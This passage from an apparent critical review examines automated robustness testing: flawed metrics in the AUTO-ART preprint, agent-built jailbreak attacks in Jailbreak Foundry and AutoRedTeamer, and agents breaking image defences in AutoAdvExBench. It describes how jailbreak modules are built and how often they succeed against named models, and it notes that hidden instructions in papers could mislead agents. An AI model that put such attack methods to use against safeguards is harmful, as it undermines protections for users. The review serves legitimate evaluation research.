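It lies between −1 and 1, and is high when the groups are tight and far apart. The reasoning is that an image deep inside a well-separated group is far from the boundary with the next class, so an attacker has to push it further. This holds only if a given change to the pixels moves the features about equally far in every model. In a fragile model, an attacker can move the features a long way with a tiny change to the pixels, however well the groups are separated.

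The evidence for RDI is therefore empirical. Song and colleagues compared it with the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly, on five image datasets and one speech dataset, and the two rose together. Adversarially trained models also had higher scores than ordinary ones in almost all cases. The attacks were fairly weak, though. On CIFAR-10, the attack was allowed to change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. The comparison shows that RDI tracks resistance to short attacks, but does not establish that it tracks robustness to a determined attacker.

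*Auto-ART* cites this paper correctly, with the right five authors, and then changes the score. The original name is Robustness Difference Index, which becomes Robustness Diagnostic Index. More importantly, Talluri replaces $D$ with $P$, the average distance between pairs of class centres, and sets negative results to zero:

$$\text{RDI}_{\text{AUTO-ART}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{P-d}{P}\right)$$

His version also adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The new and old scores are on different scales. If ten class centres are equally far from one another, then $P=\sqrt{20/9}\,D\approx 1.49D$. A model whose groups are as wide as their distance from the centre, so that $d=D$, then scores 0 in the original and 0.33 in AUTO-ART.

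Talluri's grades run from "very low" below 0.2 to "high" above 0.7. If the classes are equally spaced, an AUTO-ART score of 0.2 corresponds to −0.16 on the original scale. Song and colleagues never saw a negative score in their experiments, so in that case AUTO-ART would have given none of their models its lowest grade. Talluri says he set the grades by maximising agreement with AutoAttack's ranking, but dividing scores into grades doesn't change their order. He promises a sensitivity analysis in an appendix, but the appendix number prints as question marks and none of the appendices contains the analysis.

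### How well the score ranks models

Talluri ran RDI on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and compared its ranking with AutoAttack's. He measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs. In the printed table, the two rankings order 42 pairs the same way and reverse 3, so $\tau=39/45\approx 0.87$, slightly higher than the claimed 0.82. The robust accuracies in each reversed pair differ by about half a point or less.

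The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Talluri repeated the measurement with five random samples of images, and if he averaged five separate taus, noise in each sample would pull the average below the tau of the averaged scores. His ablation study, which removes parts of the screening phase one at a time, is harder to reconcile with the table. It reports a tau of only 0.78 for RDI alone and 0.54 for the gradient check alone. But ranking the ten models by their printed gradient scores gives 41 pairs without a reversal, including two ties, and a tau of 0.78, or 0.80 with the usual correction for ties. On these figures, the gradient check ranks models nearly as well as RDI does. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the gradient check's recalculated tau of 0.78 and the reported 0.54.

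All ten models are defended convolutional networks that AutoAttack had already tested, so the experiment provides no evidence about the transformers in Talluri's fourth gap. It also leaves out undefended networks and defences with inflated claims, which are the most important models for a screening test to recognise. RDI involves no attack and so gives no upper or lower bound on robust accuracy, which means a high score can help decide which model to test first but can't replace the test.

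### The gradient check

The other screening number is supposed to detect gradient masking. *Auto-ART* calls it the First-Order Stationarity Condition (FOSC) and defines it as the average length of the loss gradient over the test images:

$$\text{FOSC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\|_2$$

A FOSC above 0.1 "signals gradient masking", but masking that removes the gradient or shrinks it to zero gives a FOSC of about 0, the best possible score. Some of the best-known cases are of this kind. Thermometer encoding leaves an attack no gradient to follow, and the overconfident model that Croce and Hein repaired had gradients that rounded to zero.

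The value also depends on the scale of the output scores. Dividing the scores by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, shrinks the gradient of the usual loss towards zero as the constant grows. Anyone could therefore bring the value for any ordinary differentiable classifier below 0.1 without changing its robustness. A large gradient may well accompany some kinds of masking, such as the jumpy loss of the k-winners-take-all defence, but a model that is simply easy to attack would probably have one too.

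Talluri partly allows for this. The preprint describes two further signals: the gap between attacks with and without access to the gradients, and how much the gradient changes when noise is added. As described, AUTO-ART raises a flag if at least two of the three signals are present, but the pseudocode uses FOSC alone. The ablation study also counts RDI as one of the three signals, in place of the noise measure.

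The check flags two of the ten RobustBench models, the two with the lowest robust accuracy (60.27% and 43.21%). Talluri describes their low accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. But gradient masking normally makes a model look more robust than it is, so low accuracy is not evidence of masking. He offers no separate evidence that either model masks its gradients, so both flags could be false alarms.

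The claimed 92% detection rate is 11 out of 12 unnamed configurations that Talluri already knew to have masking. He also chose the threshold to detect at least 92% of these same twelve, so the result follows from that choice. Even on fresh cases, 11 out of 12 would give a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to nearly 100%. The preprint gives no false-positive rate, and without one the detection rate means little, because a check that flagged every model would detect all twelve.

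The abstract misstates this result by saying that the gate "correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of flagged configurations", which would mean that 92 of every 100 flags are right. The experiment measured how many known cases raise a flag. A reader deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know how often flags are right, and the preprint has no data on that.

According to the appendix, the full gate significantly outperforms each single signal, with $p<0.001$ for detection rates. FOSC alone detected nine of the twelve configurations (75%), and the full gate detected eleven. If the gate gained two configurations and lost none, an exact paired test gives $p=0.5$, and any other way of reaching the same totals gives a higher p-value. Counting the five random repeats as extra cases would give a lower p-value, but they use the same twelve configurations.

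### Thirty times faster

Talluri says that screening is about 30 times faster than full AutoAttack, and at one point gives the times as 12 and 360 seconds per model. His runtime table has much longer times for AutoAttack:

| Model | RDI and FOSC together | Full AutoAttack | Ratio of the two times | Printed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70 | 14.9 s | 5,420 s | 364 | 30.2 |
| WRN-28 | 6.6 s | 2,310 s | 350 | 29.8 |
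| ResNet-18 | 3.7 s | 1,080 s | 292 | 30.6 |

If the times are right, the preprint understates its method's speedup by a factor of about ten. The figure of 30 probably comes from Song and colleagues, who report that RDI takes 1/30 as long as an evaluation with PGD. They ran PGD for only 10 steps on most datasets and 40 on the others, which takes far less computation than AutoAttack. Talluri's summary table does give the comparison as "vs. PGD".

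The original figure, "30 times faster than PGD", also has a small error. Song and colleagues list PGD times for six models and give their average as 133.39 seconds, but the six times average 117.55. With RDI at 4.43 seconds, the ratio is about 27. Across models, it ranges from 3 for AlexNet, a small older network, to 33 for DenseNet161. An extractor that copied the original figure accurately would still have repeated the error.

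The speed-ups in *Auto-ART*'s ablation study can't all be right. *Auto-ART* reports that the full gate is 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but only 1.2 times faster without RDI. Removing a calculation cannot by itself make the remaining ones take 25 times as long. The slower figure may include an AutoAttack run that RDI would have made unnecessary. If so, FOSC alone should also be slow, because it lacks RDI too, but the same table lists it as 45 times faster.

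Talluri also says that the whole pipeline is 5 to 6 times faster than AutoAttack, and his times support this (863 seconds against 5,420 for the largest model). But for changes limited to 8/255, AUTO-ART's settings list a one-step attack and two versions of PGD, with no gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, so part of the time saved comes from running a weaker test.

### Several kinds of change at once

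The standard CIFAR-10 test limits the largest change to any colour value, and a model trained for this limit may fail against changes of another shape. Researchers describe the shapes with norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a change $\delta$:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value;
- $\ell_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- $\ell_1$ is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

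A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_1$ limit of 10 lets an attacker change ten of them from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Adversarial training at 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.03, so it doesn't train the model to resist changes this large.

Talluri cites MultiRobustBench to argue for testing several attacks. By his account, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and found that robustness to the worst attack was below random guessing even where average robustness had improved. In his own experiment on the ten RobustBench models, mean robustness over several kinds of change was 12.3 points lower than the usual $\ell_\infty$ result, and robustness to the worst kind was 23.5 points lower.

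The abstract also misreports the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points. The body of the preprint gives it as 11.2 points, the difference between 23.5 and 12.3. One figure also applies the 23.5-point average to a single model, Wang2023Better, as evidence of a weakness even though the model had passed a 40% threshold. The model's usual robust accuracy is 70.69%, so it would still pass at 47.2% after subtracting 23.5 points.

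The size of the drop depends on the limits, and the preprint doesn't say which ones produced it. The listed limits run from 0.01 to 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 to 2.0 for $\ell_2$ and 1 to 10 for $\ell_1$. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the standard one, most of these models would probably get almost nothing right, so the reported drop must leave out some of the settings. The choice of limits probably also explains much of the difference from MultiRobustBench. Subtracting 23.5 points from the ten models' mean robust accuracy of 63.6% leaves about 40%, far above the 10% that guessing would achieve with ten classes. Talluri calls his result consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding, but the two agree only in direction, not in level.

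"Worst case" can also mean two different things. Let $r_{i,p}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after every attack of kind $p$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_p r_{i,p}\ \le\ \min_p\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_{i,p}$$

The left side is the accuracy against an attacker who picks the best kind of change for each image, and the right side is the accuracy against one who must use the same kind for all of them. If $\ell_1$ attacks break half the images and $\ell_2$ attacks break the other half, the right side is 50% and the left side is 0%. *Auto-ART* describes its figure as a minimum over norms, which is the right side, the more lenient measure. It also lists few attacks, with only one for $\ell_1$, the norm that does the most damage. For both reasons, the real worst-case accuracy for any fixed set of limits is probably lower than the one reported.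 The basic finding, that a good $\ell_\infty$ result overstates robustness to other changes, doesn't depend on the exact number.

AUTO-ART then weakens the point in its overall security score:

$$S=0.4\cdot\text{accuracy}+0.4\cdot(1-\text{mean ASR})+0.2\cdot\text{certified robustness}$$

The score uses the mean attack success rate, so adding attacks that fail raises the score. Suppose a model has 90% ordinary accuracy, no certified robustness and one attack that always succeeds. Its score is 0.36. Adding nine attacks that never succeed lowers the mean success rate to 10% and raises the score to 0.72, although the model is as easy to break as before.

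### Which check would catch which error

A reader can find some of the errors with only a calculator, but finding others requires knowledge of how defences fail.

| Check | Errors that it would catch |
|---|---|
| Recalculate figures from the printed data | The speed-up of 30; an equation that multiplies 16 models, 9 attacks and 20 strengths and gets 180 (the product is 2,880) |
| Compare every mention of the same figure | The average-to-worst gap of 23.5 or 11.2 points; a US government risk profile with "400+ actions" in one section and "over 200" in another |
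| Follow references within the document | The missing sensitivity analysis; a pointer for the list of attacks that leads to a table comparing papers |
| Look up identifiers | One preprint identifier given for two different papers, Rebuffi 2021 and Gowal 2021 |
| Open the cited paper | The claim that RDI was tested only on convolutional networks; the altered RDI formula; the comparison with PGD that became one with AutoAttack |
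| Look for a newer version | The outdated success rate from AutoAdvExBench's preprint, although the reference is to the conference version |
| Test on new cases, including sound models | The 92% detection rate |
| Try an example with a known answer | A gradient check that passes models with no gradient |

A program could do much of the work in the first four rows, and an agent with access to the papers could attempt the next two. The most serious fault would remain even if all six checks passed. FOSC has a clear formula, a consistent threshold and a plausible name, and a reader has to know what a masked gradient looks like to see that FOSC would miss it.

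The size of the test suite is uncertain too. *Auto-ART* claims more than 50 attacks in one place and 53 in another, but its counts by category add up to at least 60, perhaps because some attacks belong to two categories. The project's page, which may describe a different version of the software, lists 43 attacks, only one of them in its category for language models. Both the page and the preprint mention more than 346 automated tests. Such tests can show that the code does what its author intended, so code that computes FOSC exactly as defined would pass them.

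### What survives

Reporting the worst result over several kinds of change is still good advice, provided that the report states the limit for each kind and counts the worst case separately for each image. Running randomised defences many times is also still good advice, because a single run may succeed or fail by luck. RDI remains a plausible way to decide which of several similar models to test first.

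Talluri also acknowledges some of the weaknesses. He says that he tuned the thresholds on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, that agreement between rankings doesn't make the scores meaningful as absolute values, and that nine sources are few. The explicit link from each gap to a module is also useful. It lets a reader trace how a misread paper led to the claim that RDI was tested only on convolutional networks, and how that claim led to a planned calibration method. This would be much harder if the system didn't record its reasons.

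The code is public, so others can put the gate through harder tests than the preprint does. They could run it on RobustBench's undefended reference network to see whether RDI gives a low score to a model with no robustness, and on thermometer encoding to see whether the gradient check flags a known case of gradient masking.

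## Reproduction studies: turning attack papers into working tests

AUTO-ART's automated tests check only whether its code does what its author intended. A published attack provides an outside standard, the success rate reported in its paper. New code that succeeds about as often under the same conditions probably carries out the same attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues) used this standard to judge 30 attacks on language models that agents had rebuilt from papers. It appeared as a preprint in February 2026, was revised in July, and was presented at ICML.

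### How Jailbreak Foundry builds a test

A jailbreak test takes a harmful request from a standard set, lets the attack alter it, sends the result to the target model and passes the answer to a judge. Only the alteration differs much from one attack to the next. Fang and colleagues therefore put the shared parts in a library of 2,014 lines, and their agents write a small module for each attack:

1. Preparation. The system converts the paper to plain text and downloads the original code, if a usable version exists.
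2. Plan. A planner agent reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification. It lists the steps of the algorithm, the exact wording of any templates and the default value of every parameter.
3. Code. A coder agent writes the module from the plan, runs it on at least one example and fixes errors until it finishes.
4. Audit. An auditor agent compares the module with the plan line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the auditor sends a list of corrections to the coder. This loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds.
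5. Matched run. The system runs the module with the paper's own dataset, target model and attack settings, and with the same judge where that is practical. It then subtracts the published ASR from the new one.
6. Refinement. If the new ASR is more than 10 points too low, another agent looks for differences that could explain the gap, and the system rewrites the module once and tests it again.

Only the planner reads the paper. The coder and the auditor are told not to, and the auditor is also told not to report a departure from the paper if the module follows the plan. The audit can therefore catch careless coding but not a misread paper. Where the original code exists, the coder and the auditor can consult it, which gives some protection. For an attack rebuilt from text alone, the matched run is the only check that could expose a planner's mistake.

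When the audit loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the module goes on to the matched run even without the auditor's approval. Eleven of the 30 attacks took five rounds, the highest number in the results. If five was the maximum, some of these attacks may never have been approved, although Fang and colleagues describe the counts as the rounds needed for approval. The eleven did no worse in the matched run, differing from the published ASR by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 7.1 points for the other 19.

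Building a module took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes. That excludes the matched run, which takes roughly the number of prompts times the attempts per prompt times the length of an attempt. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used 3.86 million tokens per attack, including 3.24 million from a cache.

The modules are also shorter than the code they replace. For the attacks with original code, the total fell from 22,714 lines to 9,549, a 58% reduction. The conclusion gives this figure correctly, but the introduction gives the reduction as 42%, which is the share that remains.

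### What a mean of +0.26 points hides

Of the 30 attacks, 22 had usable original code and 8 had only the text of the paper. The deviations ranged from −16 to +20 percentage points, and the headline result is their mean, +0.26. If $g_j$ is the new ASR for attack $j$ and $p_j$ the published one, there are two ways to average over $m$ attacks:

$$\text{signed mean}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_j-p_j)\qquad \text{mean absolute deviation}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|g_j-p_j|$$

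In the signed mean, an attack that works too well cancels one that works too badly. Four of the actual results show how completely this can happen:

| Attack | Published ASR | New ASR | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 96.0% | +8.9 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The signed deviations of these four average +0.3 points, almost the same as the headline figure, but each differs from its paper by more than 8 points, and the mean absolute deviation is 14.2 points.

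Someone who knew the average published ASR and guessed 84.3% for all 30 attacks would also get a signed mean of +0.3, without running any code. The mean absolute deviation of that guess would be 12.0 points, about twice that of the actual reproductions. So the agents did reproduce a good deal of the difference between attacks, but the evidence for this is the mean absolute deviation, not the signed mean of +0.26.

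The mean absolute deviation is 5.7 points when calculated from the printed differences and 5.9 when calculated from the success rates, because three of the printed differences are wrong. For the TrojFill attack, for example, the published success rate is 97.0% and the reproduced rate is 87.5%, a gap of 9.5 points, but the table lists 6.3. The headline mean of +0.26 agrees with the success rates, so the errors affect only the printed differences.

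Part of the 5.9 points is probably chance. More than half of the new success rates are even whole numbers, which suggests tests of 50 prompts. In a test of that size, each prompt counts for 2 points, and the standard error for an attack that works 80% of the time is nearly 6 points. Half of the published success rates are 90% or higher, so the new rates for those attacks could exceed them by at most 10 points. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that one test setting can be uninformative when the attack nearly always succeeds.

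### Corrections in one direction

The refinement step retries a reproduction that falls 11 points short but not one that overshoots by 20 points. The system keeps the rewritten module if its signed deviation is no lower than before, so in principle it would accept a change from −11 to +25.

Fang and colleagues report that refinement improved the mean deviation of six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points, though the final figures for the six attacks marked in the results table average −5.7. Without refinement, the signed mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 instead of +0.26. Four attacks exceeded their published figures by more than 10 points, and lowering just those four to their published figures would move the mean to −1.9. The near-zero mean therefore depends on correcting large shortfalls but not large overshoots.

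Some of the improvement may also be luck. An attack that falls below −10 partly because of an unlucky run will tend to do better the next time, even with the same code. Running the unchanged module again would show how much of the gain came from the rewrite.

Whether an overshoot matters depends on the purpose. Someone testing a model wants strong attacks, so it makes sense to repair only the weak ones. But then the agents are improving some attacks instead of reproducing them, and closeness to the published ASR no longer measures what they are doing. Fang and colleagues attribute at least one overshoot to such an improvement, in which retries left fewer invalid or refused outputs. A more lenient judge could also cause an overshoot, without making the test any stronger. The system replaced the original judge with GPT-4o in several cases, including three where people had done the judging.

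### Which papers were included

Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. They also limited the study to attacks that work through text and don't need the model's weights or gradients. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which supply two variants each. Each pair of variants shares most of its code, so the sample is effectively somewhat smaller than 30.

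*Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't report how many papers the system tried and failed to reproduce, so its table of 30 reproductions would look the same whether the system had attempted 30 papers or 60. The table evidently includes some poor reproductions, since two of the 30 finished more than 10 points short of the original results. The package page describes an update pipeline that searches for new papers, keeps practical text-only attacks and tracks the ones that fail. A published log of those failures would let readers calculate the success rate.

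The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below the published figures, with six of them falling short. The 22 with original code averaged 2.0 points above. The average absolute gap was nevertheless smaller for the text-only group, at 5.2 points against 6.2, because all four of the large overshoots had code. The groups contain different attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of the code itself.

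### Faithful attacks and successful attacks

A better test of the code's value is to rebuild the same attack both ways. Fang and colleagues did this for five attacks. The last column below comes from subtracting the gain that they report for each attack from its result with code:

| Attack | Published ASR | New ASR with original code | New ASR from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
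| ABJ | 82.1% | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.4% |

They report that the code raised the mean ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%, and they treat this as a gain in fidelity. The papers' own mean was 77.0%, so the versions with code averaged 9.3 points above it and the versions without code 10.5 points below. On four of the five attacks, the text-only version was closer to the published figure. The exception was GTA, which has the longest module of the 30 and lost almost half its success rate without the code. A tester who relied on that version would seriously overestimate a model's robustness.

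The same confusion affects an experiment on the three agents. For three attacks, Fang and colleagues replaced the language model behind each agent in turn with Kimi-K2.5, or removed the planner or the auditor. They treat a lower ASR as a worse result, so for ReNeLLM all five altered versions, which scored between 54% and 66%, look worse than the full system, which scored 72.4%. But the published ASR was 58.9%, and every altered version was closer to it than the full system was.

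GTA gives clearer evidence, because the full system matched the published ASR of 100%. GTA's ASR fell to 46% with Kimi-K2.5 as the planner, but only to 94% with no planner. A bad plan did far more harm than no plan, which fits a design in which the coder and auditor treat the plan as correct. Removing the auditor lowered GTA's ASR by only 2 points. All these results come from 15 runs, one for each change to each attack, so only the largest differences mean much.

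A matching ASR doesn't prove that the code is the same, so Fang and colleagues also compared four modules with the original programs by hand. They scored each module from 0 to 2 on eight features, such as the order of steps, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. All four passed, with totals between 12 and 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM passed with 13, although its ASR was 13.5 points too high. One difference was that the module used a single setting for the randomness of the model's output, while the original drew a new setting for each call. TrojFill passed with 15, although its ASR was 9.5 points too low, a gap Fang and colleagues attribute to how the programs communicate with the models.

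Fang and colleagues also followed one attack through three test cases. The original and the rebuilt version succeeded on the same two cases, though the rebuilt version needed two more tries on one of them. Their conference slides describe such checks as targeted and "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules". They hand-checked only attacks that had original code, so the reproductions made from text alone, where a misreading is hardest to detect, didn't get this check.

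### What a common test bench adds

Once the modules exist, a tester can run all of them on the same prompts with the same judge. Fang and colleagues did this on ten models, using AdvBench for the prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a mean success rate of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, with a mean of 9.13%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

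An attacker can choose the attack, so the 82% matters more than the mean. Testing only the 15 attacks that never worked would have made the model look perfectly robust. This is a strong reason to add new attacks quickly, even when the reproductions are a few points off.

The bench tests every attack with the same data and judging, but success rates still aren't fully comparable between attacks. Each attack keeps the number of attempts and the other settings from its own paper, and some use many more tokens per request than others.

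Automation also adds a risk, because attack papers and their code may contain hidden instructions that mislead the agents reading them. Fang and colleagues leave stronger protection against this to future work.

### AutoRedTeamer and a lower standard for new attacks

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses agents to turn recent papers into attacks, but its goal is attacks that work, whether or not they match the originals. The system starts with four human-written attacks. An agent searches Semantic Scholar for abstracts of jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each for novelty, difference from the existing attacks and reported success. It then proposes attacks from the highest-scoring papers and new ones that combine ideas from several papers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet implements each proposal as a module.

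The system tests the module on a subset of HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and the agent revises the code if the attack success rate (ASR) is below 30%. This threshold can filter out code that does nothing, but if an attack has a published ASR of 90%, a reproduction that succeeds only 35% of the time would still pass. The system adds passing modules to the library, and a second agent chooses attacks from it for each request, using a record of what has worked before.

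The agent added eight attacks to the original four. Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system on 240 HarmBench requests:

| Target model | AutoRedTeamer | Best of the other methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 14% (a jailbreak written by an expert) |

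Zhou and colleagues state that their system has a higher ASR on all four models, but it doesn't on GPT-4o or Mixtral. They also call it the only method with more than trivial success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the expert's jailbreak, one of the four attacks the library started with, reached half the system's ASR on that model.

In the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer achieves a 20% higher ASR on Llama-3.1-70B at 46% lower cost, but they don't name the method they are comparing it with. The 46% matches a comparison with PAIR, an older method that used 26 language model calls per test case, while AutoRedTeamer used 14. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competitor on that model, used 8 calls per test case, but its preparation took about 60,000 calls, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. Whether AutoRedTeamer or AutoDAN-Turbo needs fewer calls in total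 therefore depends on how many cases a tester runs.

An ablation on Llama-3.1-70B compares attacks by source. The agent's own attacks reached 78% and the four human ones 75%, a gap that could easily be due to chance even if the test used all 240 requests. The full library reached 82% in the table but 86% in the text. The agent's attacks were evidently useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether those taken from papers behave like the originals. The trial and final requests also come from the same benchmark, so the agent may have tuned its attacks to that kind of request.

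### Code that runs but does not reproduce the result

Jailbreak attacks are an easy case for this kind of automation, since most of the code is the same for every attack and nobody has to train a model. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from ICML 2024 and must reproduce its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. One of the papers is about adversarial training for a vision model.

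Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break its results down into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Each requirement belongs to one of three types:

- Code development: the program appears to implement a given part of the paper correctly.
- Execution: that part actually runs.
- Result match: the output agrees with the paper's finding.

The benchmark runs each submission on a fresh machine, so an agent can't pass off numbers typed in by hand as new results. A language model then marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average of these marks. Partial credit makes slow progress visible, but the score isn't the share of results reproduced. If a finding has one requirement of each type, all weighted equally, a program that looks right and runs but gives the wrong answer still earns 67%.

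The best agent reported in the paper's abstract, built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. These results date from April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so they don't reflect what agents can do now.

The difference between writing code and reproducing a result will probably matter for longer. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark, Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. The agents' programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. Full machine learning experiments usually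 take longer than a few minutes, so many submissions probably left some of them out.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later tested its method on a reduced set of Code-Dev tasks, which measure whether code looks right without running it, citing the cost and time of a full evaluation. Code that looks right is particularly weak evidence that an attack works, because a faulty attack makes the model look robust, whereas a fault in classifier training often shows up as poor accuracy.

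## Benchmark results: agents against published defences

Carlini and colleagues built the AutoAdvExBench benchmark from 46 defence papers. It grades agents on the altered images they return, not on their code, by running the defence on those images and checking whether it still classifies them correctly.

### The task and the score

For each defence, an agent can receive:

- the paper that describes it;
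- its source code;
- a correct program for running the defended model on an image;
- the limit on how far each colour value may change;
- 1,000 images to attack.

The agent must return 1,000 images, each altered within the limit, and may use any method. Carlini and colleagues set no cap on attempts, running time or cost, but they ask testers to report all three. The agent works without human guidance, whereas Carlini used a language model as an assistant in his 2023 attack on a defence called AI-Guardian.

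In early experiments, giving agents the paper describing a defence did not help them break it, and sometimes made them do worse. Carlini and colleagues explain that their agents usually got stuck before a description of the defence could have mattered. The results therefore measure how well agents attack code, but provide almost no evidence about how well they use the literature.

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of defence $j$ on the unaltered images and $U_j$ its accuracy on the agent's images. The defence counts as broken if the attack removes more than half of its accuracy, so for the 51 research implementations the share broken is

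$$\frac{1}{51}\sum_{j=1}^{51}\mathbf{1}\!\left[U_j<\tfrac{1}{2}A_j\right]$$

A program can calculate this without a judge's opinion. It checks that no colour value has changed too much, runs the defence and compares its labels with the true ones. Cheating is also difficult, because the agent hands over only images. If the scoring program uses an untouched copy of the defence, changes the agent made to its own copy don't affect the score.

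The test still depends on some conventions. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and some defences reject suspicious images instead of classifying them, so somebody has to decide whether a rejection counts as a correct answer. But a program can apply these rules in the same way to every image.

Carlini and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to defences against jailbreaks. The scoring would not carry over easily, because a judge must decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Rando and colleagues add that attacks on language models increasingly depend on human improvisation, and that defenders cannot search automatically for strong adaptive attacks.

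### Exercises and research code

The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a self-study course on evaluating robustness that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published in 2020. They resemble the capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles that security students practise on. Each reimplements a defence in code that is easy to analyse. In research code, by contrast, the weakness may be hidden among a thousand irrelevant lines, and the program may depend on libraries that are years out of date.

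The March 2025 preprint and the ICML version of July 2025 report different agents, all but the ensemble built on a single Claude model from Anthropic:

| Version | Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Preprint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML | Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

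The 13% figure is uncertain because the preprint gives inconsistent counts. Its text and its table of intermediate steps give 6 of 51 defences, which is 12%, but a figure caption gives 9 of 51. The text also says that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11, nearly twice as many as the older model, which is consistent with a count of six but not nine.

The older model did better on exercises (18 against 13) and the newer one did better on real defences (11 against 6), which the preprint treats as a sign that exercises are a poor guide. That may be right, but chance could produce both differences. The comparison in the ICML abstract is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so testing them only on exercises would have missed most of the difference.

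Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between agents' results on exercises and on real defences to the difficulty of attacking real systems. Messy code is clearly part of the reason. No agent in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Without those 16 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result would rise from 11 of 51 (22%) to 11 of 35 (31%).

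The real defences also include some that work. TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation are forms of adversarial training, and the best agent against each one left the defended model with 57% to 62% accuracy, well above the threshold. An expert might do no better by this measure. The top model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the best known attacks and would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 47%. The exercises presumably have solutions, but nobody knows how many of the 51 real defences can be broken in this sense. A perfect attacker would probably score less than 100%, in which case 37% understates the share of breakable defences that the ensemble broke.

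The all-or-nothing threshold can also hide a weak attack. One of the 51 is SODEF, a defence based on a neural differential equation. The best agent reduced its accuracy from 94.4% to 90.9%. On RobustBench, the lowest accuracy found for a model of this kind is 64.20%. Both results count as "not broken", but the 27-point difference would matter a lot to a developer choosing a defence.

### Four steps to an attack

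General-purpose methods hardly worked. Carlini and colleagues first gave three models the paper and the code and asked for an attack. None succeeded, even with eight attempts. When the models could see error messages and rewrite their code up to 30 times, each broke at most three defences. Agent frameworks designed for fixing software bugs did not do much better, because attacks produce different kinds of errors.

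They then built an agent that works through four tasks in order. It can read and write files, run code and check whether it has completed each task:

1. Run the model. The agent writes a function that takes an image as a block of numbers and returns a probability for each class.
2. Make it differentiable. It rewrites the function so that gradients can pass from the output back to the pixels.
3. Take one step. It runs the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every colour value once in the direction that should hurt the model. This tests whether the gradient is any use.
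4. Take many steps. It repeats the move in smaller steps, as PGD does, and returns the resulting images.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got furthest on the real defences:

| Task | Defences left, of 51 | Lost at this task | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
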